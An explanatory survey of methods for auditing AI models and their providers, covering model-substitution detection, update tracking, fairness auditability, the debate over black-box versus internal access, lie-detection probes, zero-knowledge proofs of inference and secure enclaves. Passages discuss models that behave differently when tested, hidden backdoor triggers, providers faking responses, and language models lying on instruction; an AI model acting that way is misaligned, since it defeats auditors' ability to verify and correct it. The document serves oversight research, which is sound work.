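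The paper's own method needs the claimed model's weights. The auditor runs each reply through the model and measures how surprising its words are compared with what the model would typically write. The auditor then picks the temperature at which the whole batch looks most typical, which accounts for much of the honest variation. Finally, the auditor flags as suspicious any reply that is still more than three standard deviations too surprising, and compares the number flagged with a threshold calibrated on honest configurations.

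With 200 requests, this method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that made no substitution. When a substitute model produced a tenth of the replies, the detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. The detection rate was zero in the worst setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

The two rival tests detected nothing at that 10% rate once they were set to accept the same honest configurations. One was Gao and colleagues' test. The other, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), checks where each live reply ranks among reference replies to the same prompt. The company adapted both tests itself, which is a reason for caution, but a separate check closer to Gao and colleagues' original sampling also detected nothing.

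An auditor of a declared property can't be as tolerant of serving changes as *API-TAIL* is, because a new default system prompt may be a legitimate way to serve the model and still double the assistant's failure rate. The declaration should therefore include the system prompt as well as the model version.

### Closed models have no public reference

Outsiders can't run a closed model themselves, but they can check resellers by comparing them with the provider's official interface. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to audit "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5, often in regions where the provider doesn't offer them. It found 17 of these services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers.

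They tested three of the services on eight models each, which makes 24 endpoints. They mainly used fingerprinting, which compares an endpoint's replies to a fixed set of questions with a database of replies from known models. Eleven endpoints matched the wrong model. Two of the services advertised GPT-5 but gave replies closest to those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

The researchers measured the tests' reliability by building six endpoints, three serving the declared model and three serving a substitute. Fingerprinting had a 3% false-alarm rate and missed 5% of substitutions. Gao and colleagues' test had a 4.67% false-alarm rate and missed 18.67% of substitutions.

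The results also depend on the prompts. One service's version of Gemini-2.5-flash matched the genuine model's fingerprint and passed the equality test on mathematics and science questions. It failed the equality test on two sets of harmful requests, and it scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% for the official service. An auditor who tested only mathematics and science would have accepted it. Prompts for an identity test should therefore come from the pool that the declaration covers.

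When the provider itself is under audit, its official interface is the service in question, so it can't also be the trusted reference. But the auditor can store replies on the day of the audit and compare later replies with them. Gao and colleagues suggest the same approach for detecting whether a service changes over time. The choice of reference determines what a match can support:

| Reference for the comparison | What a match supports | What remains unknown |
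|---|---|---|
| Published weights | The service runs the named model | Whether there are differences too small for the test |
| The provider's official interface | A reseller passes on the provider's model | Which model the official interface runs |
| Replies stored on the audit date | The service has not changed since the audit | Whether users got the audited system on that date |
| Replies to ordinary accounts on the audit date | Users and the auditor got the same system | Whether it was the declared version |

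An auditor can thus detect change using a stored sample instead of the weights, but the sample can't establish that the audited system is the version named in the declaration. For that, the auditor has to trust the provider's word or have a cryptographic commitment to particular weights.

### Detecting updates after the audit

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months to see how often services change. Each hour, they sent the letter "x", requested one token in reply, and recorded the log probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers compared averages over successive 24-hour windows and flagged only large jumps.

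The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. They had no independent record of the changes. Two of the providers they contacted didn't reply, and two declined to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly.

A test based on log probabilities had an AUC of 0.915 on a benchmark of small, known modifications, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year instead of $146. But the test requires partial access, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

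The 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues reaches comparable accuracy with query access alone. At a very low temperature, a model nearly always writes its most probable next token, so a slight change to the model usually leaves the reply as it was. The exception is an input for which two tokens are almost tied, which the paper calls a border input. If the model's scores for the two tokens differ by d and the temperature is τ, the first token appears with probability

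1 / (1 + e^(−d/τ))

At temperature τ = 0.01, two tokens with tied scores each appear half the time. If an update raises one score by 0.02, that token's share rises to 88%. If one token was already ahead by 1, the same update has no visible effect.

To find border inputs, the auditor sends many random inputs three times each and keeps those that don't always get the same reply. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the services tested. The auditor records how often each reply occurs and later repeats the same inputs to see whether the frequencies have changed. The researchers tried the method on 131 endpoints. It costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only tests.

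Such tests can be too sensitive for auditing a declared property. Log-probability tracking can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which is unlikely to raise a failure rate from 0.5% to 2%. A detected change therefore gives the auditor a reason to send another 200 requests, but it doesn't refute the declaration. Finding no change isn't conclusive either, because a new filter on medical replies might leave the reply to "x" unchanged.

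### Approving updates in advance

Repeating the audit after every update is expensive. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) study whether one audit can also cover the models that replace the current one. The owner tells the auditor which class of models the replacement will come from, such as random forests, but the auditor doesn't need to know what type of model is in use now. The auditor estimates the property from a sample of the current model's decisions, then searches the announced class for models with the same value. These models form the "prospect class", from which the owner can choose an update that preserves the property.

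The paper's main example is statistical parity, the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. A class of models is weakly auditable if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the auditor can find one model in it whose gap is as close to the current gap as the class allows, up to an error ε. It is strongly auditable if the auditor can find all the models that preserve the gap and exclude the rest.

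For weak auditing of a finite class of N models, the number of decisions the auditor needs is at most on the order of

(18/ε²) × ln(8N/δ)

For 1,000 candidate models, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 86,000 decisions. Estimating only the current model's gap would take about 1,500 if the groups are equally large. The formula covers the worst case, and the paper's experiments needed far fewer decisions. With 1,000 decisions, the error in the estimated gap was 0.023 on data about criminal reoffending and 0.008 on data about students.

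If the class is infinite, its flexibility matters instead of its size. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible pattern of yes and no. Ajarra and Basu define a smaller measure, the SP dimension, which counts two patterns as the same if the groups compare the same way in both. For example, a straight line can divide three suitable points on a plane into yes and no in all eight possible ways, but if two points belong to one group and the third to the other, only five of these count as different.

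The number of decisions needed grows in proportion to the SP dimension divided by ε², apart from a logarithmic factor in the upper bound. If the VC dimension is infinite, no finite sample is enough, even for weak auditing.

Real neural networks have a finite VC dimension, but for a large language model the bound would probably be far too large to be useful. Ajarra and Basu leave language models to future work. In their experiments, they replaced a logistic regression with a small neural network or a random forest. The method also relies on the owner to announce the right class and deploy a model from the approved part of it. Auditing the assistant again after each update is still the practical choice.

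### When the system behaves differently under test

Suppose one assistant fails on 0.5% of everyone's requests, while another fails on 0.5% of the auditor's requests and 5% of the users'. The auditor's 200 replies are equally probable in both cases, so the auditor can't use them to tell the two assistants apart. Wang's argument about missing labels has the same form. Sending 200,000 requests through the same channel wouldn't help. This is true whether the provider caused the discrepancy or the model itself responds to signs of a test.

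*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) analyses a case in which the provider has less freedom. The provider declares a class of models before the audit. After the audit, it may switch to another model in that class only if the new model gives the same answers to the audited inputs. The audit is manipulation-proof if all the models in the class that fit those answers have nearly the same value of the audited property.

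When the class of possible models is simple, an auditor can ask enough queries to identify the exact model. Suppose a lender's model approves everyone above some income cutoff, and there are 1,000 possible income levels. Ten well-chosen queries locate the cutoff, so the lender can't switch to another model in the class without contradicting its earlier answers.

The other extreme is a class of models that can produce any pattern of answers, so the answer to one input doesn't help predict the next. If the pool contains 100,000 requests and the assistant handled all 200 audited ones correctly, a model that fits those answers could fail on anything from 0% to 99.8% of the pool. Godinot and colleagues prove, for fairness measures, that no strategy for choosing queries beats random sampling against such a class, and random sampling offers little protection here either.

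Most models fall between these extremes. The paper measures their capacity by Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well a class of models can fit random labels. In experiments with standard models for tabular data, classes with more capacity left more room for manipulation. The experiments didn't include language models, but those have far more capacity than the models tested. The researchers hope their results will persuade policymakers to give regulators more than query access.

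Ajarra and Basu criticise the same consistency rule for being too strict. If the audited answers determine the whole model, the owner can't make an honest improvement without breaking the rule. Both criticisms are right, because the rule blocks useful updates to simple models and permits almost any change to flexible ones.

A second source of data can help. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) argues that if a platform controls the auditor's only interface to it, the audit establishes only that the interface complies. For the assistant, the second source could be replies to similar requests from ordinary accounts. If the auditor's account gets 1 failure in 200 requests and ordinary accounts get 9 in 200, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 3% takes about 600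 requests through each channel, for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate.

Testing through ordinary accounts won't help if the model reacts to the test requests themselves, because it will react the same way whoever sends them. In that case, the auditor needs records of real users' conversations or evidence from inside the model.

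## What does access beyond queries add?

Evidence from inside a model might reveal a fault that doesn't show in its replies, but each further step of access requires the provider to give up some secrecy. Researchers and working auditors disagree about whether an audit needs such evidence.

### The dispute

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor with only query access misses too much. An AI system accepts far more inputs than anyone can test, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter, and some failures escape any reasonable guess. For example, a model may have a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, and an auditor who never sends the trigger won't detect it. They add that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. The 200-request audit relies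 on the assumption that its requests are drawn at random from the pool the declaration covers.

Full access gives the auditor three more tools. The auditor can use gradients to calculate which change to an input would push the model towards a failure, instead of trying inputs blindly. The auditor can examine activations to look for the internal processes behind a behaviour. The auditor can also train the model a little further to find out whether it still has abilities that the developer tried to remove, since a small number of harmful examples can bring them back.

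Cen and Alur hold that query access is the minimum for a meaningful audit and often provides the strongest evidence, because replies show how the finished system behaves. The same test works on any model that takes the same kind of input, even after the developer changes the architecture. Auditors can also use queries to test situations that haven't arisen yet.

Queries may not always be enough. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. Facebook's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the company didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the weighting. Queries could have shown that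 the feed favoured such posts, but not which weight was responsible.

Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, rejects all five limitations that Casper and colleagues list. In her reply, mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), she accepts that queries can't isolate a faulty component, explain a decision reliably or suggest a repair. But she thinks an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, and that repairs are for engineers. She argues that an auditor who also sold repairs would have a reason to find problems, or to find only the fixable ones. She doesn't care about hidden bias in a system's reasoning as long as the system consistently passes the discrimination tests.

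O'Neil also says she doesn't have to guess which inputs matter, because she uses all the historical data she can get, which show how the system treated real people. This is a good answer to the problem of systems that behave differently when tested, but it requires more than query access, since a company or regulator has to hand over the records. It is closer to what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which is information about how a developer built and deployed a system. The records also don't cover inputs that nobody has sent yet, and a new system has no such records.

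Much of this disagreement is about what an audit is for. Casper and colleagues want audits to find causes and guide repairs as well as reach a verdict. For a declared property, only the verdict matters, so the question is when internal access would change the verdict.

### Claims about outputs and claims about causes

The assistant's declaration concerns outputs, so the auditor can count failures from the replies. Activations would help only if they predicted replies to requests the auditor hadn't sent. Cen and Alur reach a similar conclusion about New York City's Local Law 144, which concerns how often an automated hiring tool selects people from different groups. Because an auditor can estimate selection rates by simple sampling, Cen and Alur doubt that anything beyond query access is necessary once the auditor knows which applicants to sample.

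A claim about the worst output is harder to check. Suppose the provider declares that no request in a pool of 100,000 makes the assistant fail, and exactly one does. An auditor who sends 200 random requests has a 0.2% chance of finding it. A search that uses gradients may do much better, and gradient searches dominate research on attacking image models. These searches are harder to apply to text, because a word can't change by a tiny amount the way a pixel can. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some query-only attacks on language models are competitive, and that prompts written with human help are among the most effective.

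Gradient searches do find a different kind of failure, often using strings that look like gibberish and that a human tester would be very unlikely to try. But such a string can't refute the declaration if the pool contains only ordinary requests. The auditor may also be able to find one without the provider's cooperation. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones.

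Other claims concern what happens inside the model. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' biases. Suppose a provider declares that its assistant takes no account of users' political views. An auditor with query access can send pairs of requests that differ only in whether the user claims to be conservative or liberal, and compare the replies. This can expose sycophancy, but matching replies don't rule it out for questions the auditor hasn't asked. An auditor with access to the model's activations could train a classifier to predict the user's stated view from them. Casper and colleagues argue that if no classifier could do this, it would be stronger evidence that the assistant isn't sycophantic in this way.

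The test would probably be inconclusive. A capable language model almost certainly retains what the user has just written, so the classifier would succeed, but the auditor still wouldn't know whether the model uses that information. If the classifier failed, it might have been too crude to detect it.

Internal evidence is most useful when a declaration is about why a system gave a reply and the same reply could have different causes. The same false reply, for example, may be a mistake or a lie. O'Neil's indifference to a system's reasoning makes sense for discrimination, where the harm lies in the outcome, but it doesn't help an auditor check a declaration that the assistant never lies to its users.

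### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the paper by Cen and Alur, measured how much an audit improves with more access, more queries or more compute, and whether one of these can make up for another. Their framework has seven steps:

1. Choose the audit task, meaning the attribute ψ of the audited model that the auditor wants to know, such as a fairness gap.
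2. Choose a score for the auditor, such as the average error of the estimates.
3. Design a probe h, a model that turns whatever the auditor can observe, S, into an estimate h(S) of ψ. Train it on examples for which ψ is known, and keep other examples for testing.
4. List the auditor's resources and choose several amounts of each.
5. Train and test a probe for every combination of amounts, r.
6. Repeat this with different probe designs, and keep the best score for each combination, P(r).
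7. Draw level curves, which join the combinations that give the same score.

If a level curve joins a point with much access and few queries to one with little access and many queries, the auditor can trade access for queries. If the curves run parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't improve the audit.

In all three experiments, the lowest level of access is the model's output. The next level adds the numbers behind that output, such as a classifier's raw score or the probabilities a language model assigns to its words. Further levels add activations from the hidden layers, which are the stages of computation between input and output, starting with the layers nearest the output. "Compute" means the number of trainable parameters in the probe, not processor time.

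| | Fairness gap | Substituted response | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe judges | The size of the gap between two groups' average predictions | Whether the reported response belongs to the auditor's query or to another input | Whether a reply is a lie |
| Audited models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
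| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | about 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Score | Average error | AUC | AUC |

The researchers build the probe in blocks, one for each level of access. They train the first block on the outputs, freeze it, add a block for the next level, and repeat this for each further level. A probe with more access can therefore build on what the earlier blocks learned.

### Fairness gaps

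The classifiers in this experiment take five numbers as input, one of which marks group membership. To get a wide range of fairness gaps, the researchers rewarded some classifiers during training for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it. They measured each classifier's true gap on 10,000 separate inputs. The probe then estimated the gaps of classifiers outside its training set, using a handful of queries split equally between the groups.

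More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected, because a fairness gap is defined as a difference between two averages of outputs, so the number of outputs limits the auditor's accuracy.

Compute helps partly because of the method the researchers used. An auditor can estimate the gap without a trained probe by subtracting one group's average from the other's. The researchers' probe had to learn this calculation from 5,450 numbers for 100 queries, and with that many inputs, the smallest probes had layers only one neuron wide.

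### Substituted responses

Here a simulated developer cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to another input. The developer picks an input that resembles the query as closely as possible but for which the model makes the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. The probe receives the query and the reported response, and must classify whether the model gave that response to that query.

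With only the prediction, the AUC stayed near chance (0.50) for all query counts and probe sizes. The test classifiers were new to the probe, and each had learned from its own random data, so either prediction was plausible for any query. Averaged over all query counts and probe sizes, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUC and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added another 0.05, probably because it retains information about the input that later layers lose.

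These gains bring the average to about 0.69. That average includes probes trained on a single query per model, which stayed near chance. Results improved with more queries, up to about 100 per model, but rarely with larger probes.

The result also depends on how well the developer cheats. In a simpler version, the developer used the nearest input with the opposite prediction, without matching the model's confidence. These inputs lay close to the classifier's decision boundary, where raw scores are near zero, and access to the raw score was enough for almost perfect detection. A more skilful developer might make detection harder by inventing activations that fit the query. An auditor with the weights could defeat either strategy by running the query and comparing the answers.

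Query access could still help detect substitution despite the AUC of 0.50, because this probe scores each response on its own. An auditor could also compare replies sent to the audit account with replies sent to ordinary accounts.

### Lies

The third experiment uses Liars' Bench, a published dataset of honest and dishonest replies by language models. A user asks whether a simple statement, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", is true, and the system prompt instructs the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The dataset includes only statements that the model judged correctly under neutral prompts. A reply counts as a lie if the system prompt instructed the model to deceive and the model answered wrongly.

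The probe receives the question and the reply but not the system prompt. With query access, it works from the text, in the form of word counts compressed into a short list of numbers. Partial access adds eight statistics about the probabilities of the words in the reply, and then activations from up to six depths of the network. The following scores are averages over the four models, using the largest probe:

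| What the probe receives | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus all six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Goyal and colleagues emphasise that 3,000 transcripts without access to hidden layers score lower (0.90) than 100 transcripts with access to one (0.92), and that the best score (0.98) requires both the larger number of transcripts and hidden-layer access. The 0.90 score already relies on word probabilities, which many providers don't supply, and query access alone scores 0.86.

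Most of the benefit comes from the hidden layer nearest the output, which adds 0.13 on average. Each additional layer adds 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger adds at most 0.035. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, did about as well as the best neural probe in almost every case.

The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer |
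|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 |

The hidden layer has a higher average than more transcripts only when Qwen is included. Without Qwen, the averages are 0.905 for the hidden layer and 0.910 for more transcripts.

A more serious problem is that in this dataset every lie is a wrong answer and every honest reply is a right one. An auditor who checked the facts, such as whether Bishkek is a city, could separate them almost perfectly from the text alone. The text probe can't look anything up, so it has to rely on differences in wording. Its score of 0.86 is therefore weak evidence of what a competent auditor could achieve with query access.

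The same rule excludes honest mistakes from the dataset, so the experiment can't show whether activations help an auditor distinguish a lie from a mistake, which is the case where internal evidence would be most valuable.

The activations may also reflect the instruction to deceive rather than the lie itself. The researchers withheld the system prompt from the probe, but it was part of the input when they computed the activations. They acknowledge this possibility. Their probes did much worse on kinds of lies that they hadn't been trained on.

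Even a genuine AUC of 0.98 might not be enough for an audit. A detector with that AUC could catch 90% of lies while wrongly flagging 5% of honest replies. If 1% of the assistant's replies were lies, about 85% of the replies it flagged would be honest.

### How far the scores can be trusted

The classifiers in the first two experiments have 865 parameters each, while the language models have tens of billions. The largest fairness probes are more than 200 times the size of the models they audit, whereas in a real audit the model would be much larger than the probe. The finding that outputs suffice for fairness gaps should still carry over, because a fairness gap is defined in terms of a model's outputs. There is less reason to expect the contribution of each hidden layer to carry over from a classifier with three hidden layers to a language model with 80.

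The researchers also trained the probes on models whose true properties they knew. For fairness gaps, they used 1,155 classifiers with known gaps. An auditor of a closed assistant has no collection of similar assistants with known failure rates. For lies, they used labelled lies by the very model under audit, so an auditor would need labels for the 3,000 transcripts as well as the queries to produce them. Goyal and colleagues say their framework is for researchers in controlled conditions, not for auditors at work.

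Their contour plots are statistically flawed because they show the best test-set result from 64 runs of each combination of resources. The runs differed in their random starting points and draws of the data. Each run chose its settings without using the test data, but selecting the best run by its test score favors lucky results. If 64 probes all had a true AUC of 0.80, and chance moved each measured score by about 0.01, the best would score about 0.823 on average. The best run may also be the one with the easiest test cases, which an auditor can't choose.

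Scores close to 1 have less room to rise, so the plots understate the value of access. In the lie-detection results, Mistral's average AUC was 0.712 and its best was 0.760 with text alone, 560 transcripts and a probe of 2,000 parameters. With 3,000 transcripts, full access improved Mistral's average score by 0.206 but its best score by only 0.187.

This matters for the claim that P(r) is a lower bound. Goyal and colleagues reason that another method might do better with the same resources, so the achievable score is at least as high as theirs. That reasoning holds for a probe's true performance, which the average over the 64 runs estimates without bias for cases like those in the experiment. The best of 64 test scores isn't a safe lower bound, because it can be higher than any of those probes would achieve on fresh cases. This problem doesn't affect the lie-detection scores in the tables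 above, which are averages, but it does affect the fairness results taken from the contour plots.

Even valid lower bounds wouldn't show how much access adds. If an auditor can reach at least 0.86 with text and at least 0.98 with a hidden layer, the real difference could be 0.12, or almost nothing if a better text method exists. The fact-checking auditor is such a method. Goyal and colleagues also cite earlier work in which deception probes with internal access only weakly outperformed those without it.

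They suggest that auditors and companies could negotiate over resources, with more queries making up for less access. For the assistant's 1% limit, this trade suits the auditor, who needs more replies anyway. For lies, the extra queries would have to make up for more on some models than on others. With 3,000 transcripts and the 2,000-parameter probe, full access added 0.21 to the AUC on Mistral but only 0.08 on Gemma, and an auditor can't know in advance which a closed system resembles.

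## Can a provider prove a property without showing the model?

An auditor who receives replies, word probabilities or activations still has to trust that they came from the declared model. Cryptography can let the auditor check this instead, while the weights stay secret. The provider first publishes a commitment, which binds it to one model, and then a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a result came from that model.

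### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

To make a commitment, the provider feeds the weights and a random number into a public function and publishes the short output string. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that the string must be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the weights, and binding, meaning the provider can't feasibly find other weights that fit it. Hiding requires the random number because, without it, a competitor who suspected that the model was a copy of some open model could run the open weights through the function and compare the strings.

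A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For the assistant, the statement is that the weights behind the published string, given these 200 requests, produce these replies. An honest provider can always produce a valid proof, and a provider whose replies came from other weights has almost no chance of doing so. The audit then runs as follows:

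1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights of the named version.
2. The auditor draws 200 requests and sends them.
3. The provider runs the committed model on the requests and records the computation.
4. The provider returns the replies with a proof that they came from the committed weights.
5. The auditor checks the proof, grades the replies and counts the failures.

If the rule for failures is itself a program, the provider can run that inside the proof too and reveal only the count.

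The auditor can check the computation without repeating it. Many proof systems encode the steps as polynomials, and a false step produces a different polynomial from the correct one. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so comparing them at one random point almost always exposes the difference. With 2^124 points to choose from, a false polynomial of degree one million would pass the check less than once in 10^31 attempts. The provider commits to the polynomials before learning the point, so it can't adjust them to fit.

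None of this reduces sampling error. Two hundred proven replies support the same conclusion about the failure rate as 200 honest ones.

### An early system for small models

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system that carries out such audits on image classifiers and a small film recommender. The provider commits to the training data and the weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Anyone can then propose an audit function F, and the provider publishes F(data, weights) with a proof that it computed the function correctly.

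| Audit | What it checks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship, to within 5 percentage points | Whether the recommender ranks a film lower than it should, from 600 samples | $0.42 |
| Censorship, to within 1 point | The same, from 14,979 samples | $10.59 |
| Copyright | Whether any of 1,020 training images resembles a rightsholder's work | $108 |
| Counterfactual | How recommendations change if the provider trains on altered inputs | $8,456 |

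The censorship audit is the closest to the audit of the assistant because it estimates a share from a random sample. Making the estimate five times as precise takes 25 times as many samples and 25 times as much computation. The counterfactual audit takes a lot of computation because the provider has to train the model twice and prove both runs. The provider does almost all the computation. Proving one training step on one image took up to 328 seconds, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds.

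Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that $8,456 is only 0.07% of the average cost of a financial audit of an S&P 500 company. That comparison is too favorable to their method because it sets one small film recommender against a large corporation's accounts. Their system also reveals the model's architecture, which many providers keep secret.

A declared failure rate concerns only what the finished model does, so checking it doesn't require a proof of training. These proofs matter for claims about training data, such as the absence of copyrighted work. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extended them to large language models.

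### What proofs cost for language models

Proofs of inference, which show that a model produced a given output, have become much faster. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that earlier systems handled models of up to 13 billion parameters and took up to 15 minutes per proof. The table compares one of those systems, zkLLM, with Solberg's system and Anthropic's FlashProve. The zkLLM figures come from a test in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the FlashProve figures come from Solberg's comparison.

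| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters |
| Proving speed | 388 seconds for one inference | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 111 tokens per second, in batches |
| Size of proof | 183 kB | 134.8 MiB | About 18.8 MB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

FlashProve's model uses only 16 billion of its parameters for each token, so a proof takes less work than the model's total size suggests. By default, each proof also checks only one token, the one most likely to follow a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. Sable covers a whole reply, including the random choices made in generating it, but each proof leaks some information. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights and recommends Sable for open-weight models.

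Some other published figures are harder to rely on. *NanoZK* (2026) extrapolates its results for GPT-2, a small 2019 model, from measurements on smaller components. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* mentions a preprint that claims 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor core without describing the experimental setup.

At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, proofs for all 200 audit requests would cost about $13 and take one GPU about five hours. That is affordable for an audit but not for every reply to every user, because a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the reply.

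These systems also prove something about a slightly different model from the one providers normally run. Ordinary inference uses floating-point numbers, and its results can change with the order of additions or the number of requests the server handles together. A proof needs one exact answer, so Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses only integers. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most probable token at 86.3% of positions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the integer versions of two other models scored 1.4 and 1.7 percentage points below the originals. Both drops exceed the assistant's entire allowance of 1%, so a result for the integer version can't be assumed to hold for the original. The provider would have to serve the integer version to users as well. Solberg's serving software does this at 79% of the speed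 of a common 8-bit format when it handles 32 requests at once.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead leaves the serving software unchanged and checks randomly chosen blocks of the computation, allowing for rounding. At the default setting, a provider could skip almost half of the computation or substitute almost half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Song, an independent researcher, has produced proofs for replies from a model with 0.6 billion parameters but has not yet shown that the newest version of the system hides everything it should.

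*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that samples more sparingly. The provider opens only the values along one path through the network, and the client checks them in about 12 milliseconds. Each proof must include the weights on that path, so it reveals a small part of the model.

### Having the provider do most of the grading

Proofs of inference establish where the replies came from, but somebody still has to grade them, and human grading may cost more than the computation. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* shifts most of this work to the model's owner. The claim is again the average of a yes/no rule over records that a generator produces. Let g be the gap between a rate that the audit should accept and one that it should reject. The simplest version has four steps:

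1. The auditor sends a short random seed, from which both parties generate the same list of about 1/g² records.
2. The owner runs the model on every record, grades the outputs and sends the verdicts.
3. The auditor checks that their average agrees with the claim.
4. The auditor picks about 1/g of the records at random, runs and grades them independently, and rejects the claim if any verdict is wrong.

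The owner needs many records because the random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. The auditor needs to check only a few of them because, to shift the average by g, the owner has to falsify at least a share g of the verdicts, so each random check has a probability of at least g of finding a false one.

For g = 0.01, the owner grades on the order of 10,000 records and the auditor on the order of 100, ignoring constant factors. If the owner had falsified 1% of the verdicts, 100 checks would have a 63% chance of catching it and 300 would have a 95% chance, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. The paper proves that no protocol can improve on these orders of magnitude.

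The owner's help reduces the auditor's work less when failures are rare. An auditor working alone needs about 15,400 records to tell a rate of 50% from 51%, but only about 800 to tell 1% from 2%, because results vary less when nearly every reply is good. With the owner's help, about 300 checks would be enough in either case. The method is more useful for the assistant when the excess in its failure rate is small. Telling 1.1% from 1% took about 63,000 requests without help. With help, the auditor would grade about 3,000 and the owner would grade well over 63,000.

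This scheme requires only query access to the model, but it also requires what the paper calls gray-box access to the generator, which means that anyone who enters the same seed must get the same record. A numbered pool of requests would work as the generator, with the seed selecting the numbers. If the requests can only come from real users, the auditor must collect all 10,000 and send them to the owner, but still grades only about 100.

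If the generator is public, the parties can also take its seed from a lottery drawn after the owner has fixed the model. The owner then grades the records once, and any number of auditors can check the verdicts. Each auditor must keep its choice of spot checks secret until the owner has sent the verdicts.

Honest disagreement about grades can make the scheme unworkable. If the two parties disagree on a share κ of yes/no verdicts, the usable gap shrinks from g to η = g − 2κ. The owner's work grows in proportion to 1/η² and the auditor's in proportion to g/η². With g = 0.01, disagreement on 0.4% of records reduces η to 0.002, which raises the owner's evaluations from 10,000 to 250,000 and the auditor's from 100 to 2,500. If they disagree on 0.5%, which could easily happen when people grade borderline replies, η falls to zero and the guarantee disappears.

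The protocol assumes that the owner can't change the model after learning which records are in the test. A commitment, with proofs that the spot-checked replies came from the committed model, could enforce this.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer that shields code and data from the rest of the machine and, according to *AI Identity* (2026), even from the hardware's owner. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the provider and the auditor load the model, the audit code and the test data into an enclave and run the benchmark there. The hardware then produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software ran, and the parties publish it with the result in a public registry.

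Auditing a model inside an enclave takes much less compute than a cryptographic proof because the enclave runs the model once, in the model's ordinary arithmetic. The auditor can also keep the test data from the provider, whereas in a zero-knowledge audit the provider has to see the data to run the model on it.

In exchange, the auditor has to trust the hardware. Song lists the chip maker's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. Anyone who obtained the signing keys could attest to a benchmark that never ran. The provider may also own the machine, which would give it unlimited time to attempt a physical attack. An attestation identifies the audit code but doesn't show that the code is correct, so both parties need to inspect it first.

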